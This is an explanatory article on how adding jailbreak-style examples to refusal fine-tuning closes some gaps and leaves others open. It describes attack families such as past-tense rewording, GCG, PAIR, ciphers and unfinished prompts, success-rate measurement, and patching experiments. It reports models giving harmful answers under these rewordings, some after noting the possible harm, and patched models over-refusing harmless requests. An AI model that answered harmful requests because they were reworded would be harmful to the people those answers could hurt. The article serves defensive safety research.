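# Adding attack-style examples to fine-tuning data: which jailbreak gaps it closes and which it leaves open

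## How refusal training leaves gaps, and how a patch is measured

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case harmful requests paired with refusals. By this stage the model already knows a lot and usually does what users ask, so refusals are exceptions to its general tendency to help.

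A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around those exceptions and obtains an answer the model was supposed to withhold. Many jailbreaks are reformulations, which keep the meaning of a request but change its tense, language or framing. A developer who learns of one can patch it, usually by collecting examples of that reformulation, pairing them with refusals and fine-tuning the model again. Judging whether the patch works is harder than it sounds, because published success rates often measure different things.

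### How a model learns to refuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, describes two kinds of training data. The first is demonstrations, which pair a harmful request with a written refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate these refusals, which makes it more likely to respond in the same way to similar requests. The second is comparisons, which contain a harmless and a harmful answer to the same request, with the harmless one labelled as better. Developers then use reinforcement learning, or a more direct method called direct preference optimisation, to shift the model towards the preferred answers. With either kind of data, they also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that refused everything would be useless.

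*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from an existing safety-tuning dataset and found that most of the refusals open with a stock phrase declining the request and then give a reason. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that this sort of fine-tuning mostly affects the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply, which suggests that a prompt that changes how the reply begins gets past much of the training.

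Adversarial training applies the same idea repeatedly. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, train it to behave correctly on those inputs, and search again. A patch by example is one round of this process, though outsiders often do the search and publish what they find. The method came from image classification. Shah and colleagues note that after a decade and more than 9,000 papers, anyone with full access to an image classifier can still easily find inputs that fool it. They doubt that training alone can make a language model fully resistant, and want other safeguards around the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks in the age of AI agents, lists further kinds of safety training, including removing harmful knowledge and teaching the model to reason about safety.

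### Why no set of examples is complete

Covering 100 harmful topics in 50 languages, 20 framings (such as a story or a school exercise) and three tenses would take 300,000 examples, even with only one sentence per combination and none written in code. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) argue in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that nobody can put every reformulation into the training data, so refusal training has to generalise from a few examples per harmful behaviour.

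Refusal training often does generalise. The same paper cites work in which preference training done in English carried over to other languages, possibly because models represent the same idea similarly across languages. But the generalisation stops in places a person would not predict, such as a change from present to past tense.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of where refusal training stops working, proposes two failure modes. Mismatched generalisation occurs when an input lies outside what the safety training covered but within what the model learned in pretraining, which draws on far more varied text. Competing objectives occur when the model's training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse.

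A harmless example can illustrate both failures. Suppose a library's chatbot has been trained, using questions in plain English, not to reveal the endings of detective novels. Mismatched generalisation occurs when a reader asks in Morse code for an ending and the chatbot names the murderer, because it learned Morse code in pretraining but was never trained to refuse requests written in it. Another reader asks in plain English for a cheerful, complete plot summary whose narrator never holds anything back. The refusal training covers this request, but a refusal would break the instructions about style. If the chatbot reveals the ending, the cause is competing objectives.

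Wei and colleagues built attacks from this idea and tried them on 32 harmful requests. To test competing objectives, they compared an instruction to open the reply in an eager tone with a near-identical one that asked for a neutral greeting. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests under the eager version and 6% under the neutral one, while Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused under both. To test mismatched generalisation, they put the requests into a common computer encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them harmfully, but the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of the text. Each new skill a model acquires can therefore open a gap that the old fine-tuning examples did not need to cover.

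This evidence is indirect because Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models, so they inferred the causes from the models' behaviour. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for such failures were insufficiently understood.

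If this account is right, adding examples should fix mismatched generalisation more easily than competing objectives. Mismatched generalisation arises when the training examples cover too few reformulations and topics, so more examples are the natural remedy. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training objective itself, which trades safety off against other goals, and argue that more data or a larger model will not remove the conflict. Examples might still teach a model to recognise one particular prompt that exploits the conflict. Real attacks also combine the two failures. The most effective fixed combination in Wei and colleagues' tests got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the requests.

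### Attack families and test sets

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work by the same kind of reformulation or search. The ones that come up most in research on patching are these:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is an automated search for a string of characters that, added to a request, makes a refusal less likely.
- PAIR uses a second language model to revise the request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies.
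- TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores several lines of revision at once and drops the unpromising ones.
- AutoDAN recombines and mutates readable prompts, in the manner of a genetic algorithm.
- Persuasion surrounds the request with the kinds of appeal that sway people.
- Ciphers put the request into a code or an unusual encoding.
- Translation puts it into another language, often one with little text online.

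Researchers measure attacks and defences on shared sets of prompts. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 borderline but harmless ones on matching topics. HarmBench's test set has 400 harmful requests. WildJailbreak is a large training set of harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and some in the form of a jailbreak. XSTest and OR-Bench are used to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and contain innocent questions that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses both and counts evasive answers as refusals, along with open ones.

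### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If an attacker can try each request up to $k$ times, one harmful answer is enough for the request to count as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the figure is a share of requests, not of attacks. With 20 attempts allowed, a request that first gets a harmful answer on the twentieth attempt counts the same as one that gets it on the first.

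So the number of attempts can make an enormous difference. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% over 20 attempts, 63% over 100 and 98% over 392. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for GCG, and found that the study had sampled 392 answers per request for its own method but only one for GCG.

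The same problem affects how patches are measured. Suppose a patch cuts an attack's chance of success per attempt from 10% to 1%. A test with a single attempt would show a 90% drop in successes, but over 100 attempts the chance of at least one success would fall only from nearly 100% to 63%, so the patch would do little to stop a patient attacker.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ stays fixed. An attack such as PAIR violates these assumptions because it uses each reply to revise the next attempt. Requests also differ in how easily they can be broken. If all 100 requests in a test have a 1% chance per attempt, about 63 will be broken within 100 attempts each. If two have a 50% chance and the other 98 have none, the single-attempt success rate is still 1%, but the rate after 100 attempts is only 2%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of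 Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. Under their model, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many requests are close to impossible to break. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text was less successful than another attack after one attempt but more successful by fifteen.

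Jailbreak tests need a baseline for repetition alone, because a model may eventually answer a harmful request that is sent many times unchanged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times each. Their strictest scoring method had found no harmful answers on a single attempt, but over 100 attempts it found at least one for half of the requests. In a rough manual check, the share was 42%.

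### How the judge changes the figure

A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides which answers are harmful. The crudest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful jailbreak. Others are classifiers trained on human ratings, or language models that follow written scoring instructions.

The scoring method can affect the measured success rate more than the attack does. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four languages with little online text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and scored three models' answers in three ways. Phrase-matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. When they read 50 answers selected from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it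 or helping with it.

Using a better judge does not solve the measurement problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human annotators labelled 6,642 answers that models had given under attack. On a balanced sample of these answers, four widely used automated judges did little better than chance on average. This somewhat overstates the judges' overall weakness, because the annotators saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded plain refusals that are easy to classify. Still, an attack's success rate counts flagged answers, so false alarms inflate it. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

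False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the model gives 100 independent answers to each request, the judge will flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

A judge's errors can also distort the comparison of a model before and after a patch. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors undercount harmful answers from one system and overcount them from the other. Fine-tuning can change a model's style of answering as well as its willingness to answer, so part of an apparent improvement may come from the judge's errors. The obvious precaution is to check a sample of answers from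 both the old and the new model by hand.

### Three meanings of a closed gap

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests wrapped in a short story, using examples about fraud and weapons. Even with the same number of attempts and the same judge, "the patch closed the gap" could mean that the model now refuses story-wrapped requests on new topics, variants of the story wrapper, or other families of attack.

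The test on held-out topics keeps the reformulation used in training but changes the subject. For example, it might ask for a short story about stalking when the training examples included short stories but never mentioned stalking. A pass shows that the model has learned more than to refuse the specific stories it was trained on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion included this test in their fine-tuning experiment, training on reformulations of 50 harmful behaviours and testing on 50 others.

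The test on held-out variants changes the reformulation slightly, presenting the request as a film script or an exchange of letters. A patch that relies on surface features of the training stories will start to fail here. The test on held-out families replaces fiction with a different kind of reformulation, such as translation or a cipher. Of the three tests, this one is closest to what a determined attacker would do.

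Replaying old attack strings is an easier test than searching for new ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two OpenAI models with GCG strings that other researchers had found by searching on an open model called Vicuna. The strings succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 1% with the newer GPT-4o. The gap was closed for those strings, but the test does not show whether a fresh search would find variants that work. GPT-4o was still vulnerable to a different family of attack, in which requests are put in the past tense.

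In an earlier case, Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. They tested three role-play prompts that had each drawn harmful answers from GPT-4 on at least half of the requests. With Claude, two of the prompts never worked and the third worked on 9% of requests. Other types of attack still succeeded, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried worked. Claude also refused a harmless control question in the role-play format, so some of its resistance may have been to role play itself rather than to harmful content.

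## A controlled test of one gap: requests put in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in July 2024 that GPT-4o resisted nearly all the old GCG strings but answered most harmful requests when they were rephrased as questions about the past. They also ran a small but well-designed test of a fix.

All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the attack's success rates are out of date. The effect of adding past-tense examples to the fine-tuning data is of more lasting interest.

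### The attack

A slight rewording turns "Explain how to bake sourdough bread" into "How did people bake sourdough bread?", and someone who wanted a recipe could probably bake from the answer to either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench as a past-tense question up to 20 times, with the wording varying at random, and sent the results to the target model. They did not search for strings or use the target's earlier replies. They also left out known tricks that would probably have raised the success rate, because they wanted to expose a gap in refusal training rather than build the strongest possible attack.

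Three judges scored the replies. GPT-4 gave each reply a mark from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe and was told to use "unsafe" only for replies containing specific harmful details. The third judge was a simple rule that looked for stock refusal phrases.

The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded. The columns for direct and future-tense requests use the GPT-4 judge. Past-tense and future-tense reformulations each had 20 attempts.

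| Model | Direct request | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Past tense, phrase rule | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 32 | 11 |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 61 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 73 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 68 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 70 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 80 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 73 | 61 |
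| R2D2 (trained against GCG) | 23 | 98 | 56 | 79 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 77 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 82 | 56 |

GPT-4o's jump from 1% to 88% may reflect both the change in tense and a difference in the number of attempts, since the paper does not state how many times each direct request was sent. But the first past-tense attempt alone succeeded on 57% of requests, so repetition accounts for the smaller part of the rise.

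The attack also worked much more easily on some requests than on others. If every request had a 57% chance of success per attempt, all 100 would almost certainly have succeeded within 20 attempts, but 12 did not. For many of the models, success rates began to level off after about ten attempts, though more attempts can still raise them. On a different set of 50 requests, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o on every one within 100 attempts.

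The judges' success rates for a single model differed by as much as 42 percentage points. For Claude-3.5 Sonnet, the Llama-3 judge counted fewer than half as many successes as the GPT-4 judge. I would not put much weight on the exact figures or on small differences between models, but the success rate rose for every model under all three judges.

The low figure for Llama-3 8B also needs qualifying, because it was the only model given an additional standing instruction to be safe.

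For most models, the attack worked almost every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more words that are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. They also noticed that the attack worked less well on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, than on requests that needed only general knowledge. This makes sense, because a model can answer a question about how people once did something without writing the poem.

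### How much of the effect is the tense

Many JailbreakBench requests are instructions to write or produce something. The attack turned them all into questions in the past tense, so either the question form or the tense could have caused the refusal training to fail.

The future-tense experiment helps separate the effect of the past tense from the effect of turning an instruction into a question. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the attack with questions about the future. Claude-3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 53% to 5%, so the past tense mattered a great deal for that model. GPT-4o's fell only from 88% to 61%, and Gemma-2 9B's from 74% to 59%. For those two models, much of the weakness seems to come from something the two attacks share, such as the question form or the 20 attempts. Present-tense questions with the same number of attempts would have settled this, but the paper doesn't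 test them.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest two possible reasons why the past tense works better than the future tense. The refusal examples used in training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It would also be difficult to repeat exactly, because the appendix of the conference version prints the past-tense rewriting instructions twice and omits the future-tense ones. This is presumably a copying error, since the results for the two tenses differ so much.

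### Reasoning models gave vaguer answers

The 2025 conference version added two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had trained them to reason about its usage policies and reported large improvements on its hardest jailbreak tests. The past-tense attack still succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, according to the GPT-4 judge.

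After reading the answers, Andriushchenko and Flammarion caution that many would be less useful to an attacker than those two figures imply. Some gave general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself, and others left out the details of a recipe. Not all of the answers met OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak. The Llama-3 judge, which required specific details, put both models at 50%. The two researchers think the reasoning training made the answers less informative without making refusals much more common.

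When attacks succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning often included an acknowledgement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. The model had evidently detected the possible harm in those cases, so a failure to recognise it cannot fully explain why the attacks worked.

OpenAI had also placed a filter in front of these models. It blocked 78% of the direct requests on average, but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The rewording weakened two safeguards, although nobody had designed it to get past the filter.

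### Training on the past tense

For the patch, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had refused every direct request but failed on 74% of them in the past tense. The procedure had four steps:

1. They split the 100 harmful requests at random into 50 for training and 50 for testing.
2. They produced 394 past-tense reformulations of the training requests, about eight for each, and paired every one with the same one-line refusal.
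3. They mixed these with ordinary conversations from a public dataset called OpenHermes-2.5. They made four mixes, in which refusals formed 2%, 5%, 10% or 30% of the examples.
4. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each mix, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and attacked each copy with past-tense versions of the 50 test requests, again with 20 attempts.

They measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's 100 borderline but harmless requests.

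The percentages are easy to misread. A 30% mix sounds like much more refusal training than a 2% mix, but all four contained the same 394 refusals. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed. If refusals make up a share $r$ of the mix, the number of ordinary conversations is

$$394 \times \frac{1-r}{r},$$

which gives the second column below.

| Share of refusals | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Llama-3 judge | Phrase rule | Over-refusal |
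|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | – | 74% | 47% | 73% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 10% | 38% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,490 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,550 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 920 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The 30% mix is the 2% mix with 95% of the ordinary conversations removed. Removing them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and it refused 61 of the 100 harmless ones. The success rate of past-tense attacks had already reached zero with the 5% mix, so moving to the 30% mix added no measurable protection, while over-refusal nearly tripled.

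No mix brought the attack's success rate near zero while keeping over-refusal near the original 3%. The 2% mix came closest on over-refusal, but the attack still worked on about a quarter of requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that this compares well with Llama-3 8B, which had a similar attack success rate (27%) and refused 19% of the harmless requests. They expect more data would improve the trade-off further. They never varied the number of attack examples, so their experiment cannot confirm this or show whether 50 examples would have worked as well as 394.

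The 2% mix is the best evidence that the model learned something specific about past-tense requests. It cut the past-tense attack's success rate by about two thirds, while over-refusal rose by only three requests in 100, an increase that could easily be chance. With the 30% mix, the success rate fell to zero, but the model also refused 61% of borderline harmless requests, so the zero could partly reflect a general increase in refusals, whatever the tense. A stronger design would have included a comparison model trained on 394 refusals of direct requests. If that model had resisted the past-tense attack equally well, the tense of the examples would not have mattered.

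Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard the experiment as confirming Wei and colleagues' diagnosis of mismatched generalisation. The diagnosis does predict this result, but a successful patch is weaker evidence about why the attack originally worked, since examples might also patch an attack that exploits competing objectives.

### What zero successes in 50 can establish

A success rate of 0% on 50 requests does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose the attack could break a share $p$ of all similar requests within 20 attempts. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives

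$$p = 1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 2% for the 10% mix is a single request, so it is no reason to think that this mix protected the model less well than the 5% mix. The 24% for the 2% mix is 12 requests out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

More attempts per request could also produce successes. The test made 20 attempts on each of 50 requests, and none of the 1,000 replies was a success. If all requests were equally hard to break, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would break about 26% of requests with 100 attempts each, and about 95% with 1,000. These are worst cases, and the real figures may be far lower.

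The starting figure of 74% may not be directly comparable with the patched models' scores. It matches the result for all 100 requests, while the patched models' scores are all even percentages, which is consistent with a test on 50. The paper does not give the unpatched model's score on those 50 alone. But the other half could contain at most 50 of the 74 successful requests, so at least 24 were in the test half, and the starting rate there was at least 48%. The fall to zero is much too large to be explained by how the requests were split.

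The "new topics" were requests the patched model had not trained on, but it had probably trained on others about the same broad kind of harm. JailbreakBench has ten requests in each category, so a random half of the full set almost certainly includes some from every category. Nobody tested whether training on fraud and hacking, for example, would protect against past-tense requests about harassment.

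### A repetition on four open models

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, repeated the 5% and 30% mixes on four open models as a comparison for their own method, which adjusts selected components inside the model. They used the same kind of attack with 20 attempts, and GPT-4.1 as the judge. They measured over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each cell below lists the percentage before the patch, after the 5% mix, and after the 30% mix.

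| Model | Training examples in total | Past-tense success | Refusal on OR-Bench-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 42 → 21 → 3 | 28.9 → 50.8 → 80.3 | 68.2 → 67.8 → 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 51 → 47 → 0 | 12.9 → 38.8 → 98.5 | 74.2 → 74.3 → 74.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 38 → 0 → 0 | 70.5 → 89.0 → 94.9 | 72.2 → 43.1 → 65.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5,000 | 28 → 21 → 8 | 43.5 → 57.9 → 91.8 | 60.5 → 59.0 → 58.4 |

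The 30% mix cut the success rate of past-tense attacks to 8% or less on all four models, but it had a severe side effect. Qwen2.5-7B refused 98.5% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, so its perfect score against the attack is almost meaningless.

The 5% mix, which had reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to zero, had very uneven effects here. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack succeeded on 47% of requests instead of 51%, a difference well within chance, while refusals of harmless prompts tripled. One likely reason is the small number of attack examples. Park and colleagues fixed the training set at 1,000 examples, so a higher percentage meant more refusals, and the 5% mix contained only 50, compared with 394 in the original experiment. But the number of refusals cannot fully explain the results, because the same 50 halved the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, while 250 had little effect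 on OLMo-2-7B.

Counting a request as broken if any of 20 attempts succeeds may also hide some progress. If a patch lowered the chance of success on a request from 50% to 15% per attempt, 20 attempts would still break it 96% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B may therefore have become harder to break on each attempt, but the paper does not give the single-attempt success rate that would show this.

With the 5% mix, the attack success rate on Gemma-2-9B fell to zero, but the model's MMLU score also fell, from 72.2 to 43.1. Park and colleagues present this drop as a drawback of plain fine-tuning, which it clearly is, but the refusals are unlikely to be the main cause, since the 30% mix contained six times as many and did much less damage. Something else probably went wrong in the training run, and a model that has lost so much general ability may fail to give harmful answers for that reason alone.

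The original experiment remains the better test of new topics. Park and colleagues describe training on 100 past-tense prompts from JailbreakBench and testing on past-tense versions of JailbreakBench requests, but they don't mention keeping the two sets separate. The models had therefore probably trained on many of the test requests, which makes the low success rates less impressive and the failure on Qwen2.5-7B more striking.

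The two papers also show that absolute success rates mean little outside the set-up that produced them. Both attacked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 9B before any patch, with 20 past-tense attempts per request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a 74% success rate, while Park and colleagues measured 38%. Park and colleagues used a newer judge and added a short standing instruction, and either change may have contributed to the difference.

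Park and colleagues also applied the 30% recipe to two other attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, training a separate model for each. The attack success rate fell from 15% to 2% for GCG, and from 30% to 0% for LogiBreak, which rewrites requests in the notation of formal logic. The side effects were the reverse of those with the past tense. Refusals of harmless prompts on OR-Bench-Hard dropped from 28.9% to about 2%, and refusals of openly toxic prompts from 88.5% to 66.1% after the GCG patch and 59.3% after the LogiBreak patch.

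A possible explanation is that strings of odd characters and logical notation are easy to tell apart from ordinary writing. A model could learn to refuse anything that looks like them and answer everything else, especially when the other 70% of its training examples are helpful answers. Past-tense questions look like ordinary questions, so learning to refuse them also makes the model refuse ordinary questions. Park and colleagues did not test this, but it fits their figures.

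### Reformulations the patch never met

The fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports the fairly narrow claim that training on past-tense versions of some harmful requests protects against past-tense versions of others. In July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote that defending against past-tense reformulations was feasible, and the conference version of their paper narrows that claim by adding the word "specifically".

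Even as a test of past-tense requests alone, this was fairly easy, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both the training and the test reformulations, and the paper describes only one set of instructions for writing them. The patched model may have learned to recognise GPT-3.5 Turbo's typical phrasing. Past-tense questions written by people or by a different model would have been a harder test of held-out variants.

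The paper does not report testing the fine-tuned models on future-tense requests, translation, ciphers or role play. A future-tense test would have been easy to run, because the method for producing the requests already existed. It would have been especially informative on the model trained with the 2% mix, which had not simply become much more likely to refuse. Before fine-tuning, future-tense attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded for 25% of requests. If that rate had stayed near 25% after fine-tuning, the training would have closed the past-tense gap but left the future-tense gap open.

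Andriushchenko and Flammarion also do not report putting the harmless borderline requests into the past tense. Yet this patch seems most likely to cause wrongful refusals on harmless questions about the past. A model trained to refuse 394 questions about what people used to do might also refuse a pupil who asks how medieval armies besieged castles.

Park and colleagues checked whether protection against past-tense requests carried over to GCG and LogiBreak, but only for models patched with their own method. For the models that received plain fine-tuning, neither paper gives a success rate for any attack missing from the training data.

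## Tests on attack families left out of training

A developer who patches a model against past-tense questions would like to know whether the patch also helps against other kinds of attack. Several research groups have tested this by training models on some attacks and measuring their resistance to others. The results range from almost no transfer to almost complete transfer. The groups trained only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

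### Training against optimised strings

R2D2 has the highest attack success rate in the table of past-tense results. It is a version of Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with added adversarial training against GCG. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the training method, reports that GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B. R2D2 also resisted every other attack in the comparison better than plain Zephyr, but the gains were smaller for attacks that work very differently from GCG, such as PAIR and TAP.

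Training against GCG therefore gave R2D2 some protection against attacks left out of its training, but very little against past-tense questions. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, the past tense raised the success rate against R2D2 from an already high 23% to 98%, or from 21% to 56% according to the stricter Llama-3 judge. They did not test plain Zephyr, so it is unknown whether GCG training lowered the past-tense success rate at all, but it can't have lowered it by much, since the rate was still 98%.

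For every model except R2D2, past-tense questions succeeded more often than future-tense ones under all three judges. For R2D2, future-tense questions succeeded more often under two of the three judges (65% against 56%, and 87% against 79%), so its weakness seems to extend to reworded questions in general.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied the difference between training and test attacks in a more controlled way. They worked mostly with classifiers, language models fine-tuned to choose between two labels, such as spam and not spam. An attack succeeds if it flips a correct label, so no judge is needed. In each round of training, they ran GCG against the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90%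 to below 20%.

They then tested the trained models on three changes to the attack:

- **Another search method.** BEAST, a weaker attack than GCG, builds its string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates. Protection carried over to BEAST at every model size.
- **A small change of position.** GCG normally puts its string at the end of the prompt. When Howe and colleagues inserted it 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
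- **A large change of position.** With the string at the start of the prompt, no model size resisted reliably. They ran this test only once per model because it was expensive.

Moving the attack string to the start of the text weakened the defense more than switching to a different attack algorithm. A classifier may learn to give less weight to the end of the text, which would help against any string placed there but not against one at the start.

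The strength of the training attack mattered too. When Howe and colleagues trained on random strings and tested with GCG, the attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models improved less. Training on weak examples that take little compute to produce may therefore prepare a model poorly for a stronger attack. However, these results are for classifiers such as spam filters, which have no general refusal behavior that training could strengthen.

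### Training on unfinished sentences

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied harmful requests that stop mid-sentence, which can lead the model to finish the sentence before it refuses. They sorted the sentence openings that prompt this into nine kinds. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced harmful text for 57.9% of unfinished requests, compared with 32.9% of complete ones.

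For the patch, they paired 1,000 unfinished harmful requests with immediate refusals, using three kinds of opening. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The training requests and test questions came from different datasets, so the test covered new requests as well as new openings.

Among the openings covered in training, the patch clearly improved results for one kind, both in the success rate and in how soon the refusal came, but barely changed results for the others. Among the openings left out of training, results improved clearly for one kind and stayed about the same or got worse for most of the rest. Oddly, complete requests benefited more than the unfinished ones that the training was meant to fix.

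Kim and colleagues report that the model was more vulnerable to most of the unseen kinds of opening after the patch, but they call the changes marginal. With 210 questions for each kind of opening, a change of less than about nine percentage points could be due to chance, if the two test runs are treated as independent. The results are better evidence that the protection didn't extend to unseen openings than that the patch did harm.

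The same recipe made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner, but it also made the model produce harmful text more often and lowered the quality of its writing. Kim and colleagues think the stock refusals clashed with Qwen3's usual approach of reinterpreting a harmful request as something safe instead of openly declining it.

They explain the uneven results on Llama as shortcut learning. The model can easily learn to refuse when it sees a distinctive phrase, but not when the phrase is also common in harmless writing. Refusing at once also conflicts with finishing a sentence coherently, which resembles the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues expected to persist even with more examples.

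But Kim and colleagues' experimental setup may have contributed to the failure to transfer. Their training examples put the request and the refusal in separate labelled fields, whereas their main tests seem to have used bare text. When they added Llama's normal chat formatting, which marks where the user's message ends, the untrained model's success rates were almost the same for unfinished and complete requests (18.2% and 16.7%), so the change of format could explain part of the failure. The judge was also lenient, counting any harmfulness score above zero as a success. On one kind of opening, it counted 63.3% of the untrained Llama's answers as harmful, while human raters counted 47.1%.

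### The same training with two sets of attacks

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the same way but on different attacks. For the first copy, they used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter attacker model to rewrite harmful requests, without giving it any examples of jailbreaks. The reward multiplied a score for getting past the target's refusals by a score for how well the answer served the original request, so a rewrite that dropped the harmful part received a low reward even if the target answered it.

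The defender was first trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for refusing about 800 successful rewrites and about 800 plain harmful requests. This raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on the best of these refusals, some refusals written by another model, and some harmless conversations. For the second copy of Llama, the researchers replaced the rewrites with prompts produced by PAIR.

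They measured the results with the StrongREJECT score, which reflects both how often a model answers and how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Each answer gets

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate how convincing and how specific the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and a fully convincing and specific answer scores 1. An answer with $c=4$ and $s=3$ scores 0.625.

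The table gives the average score on 100 requests from JailbreakBench and 100 from BeaverTails, a large collection of prompts and answers with safety labels. Lower scores are better. The translation attack used Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani.

| Attack | Requests | Before training | Trained on the attacker's rewrites | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.451 (−28%) | 0.080 (−87%) |
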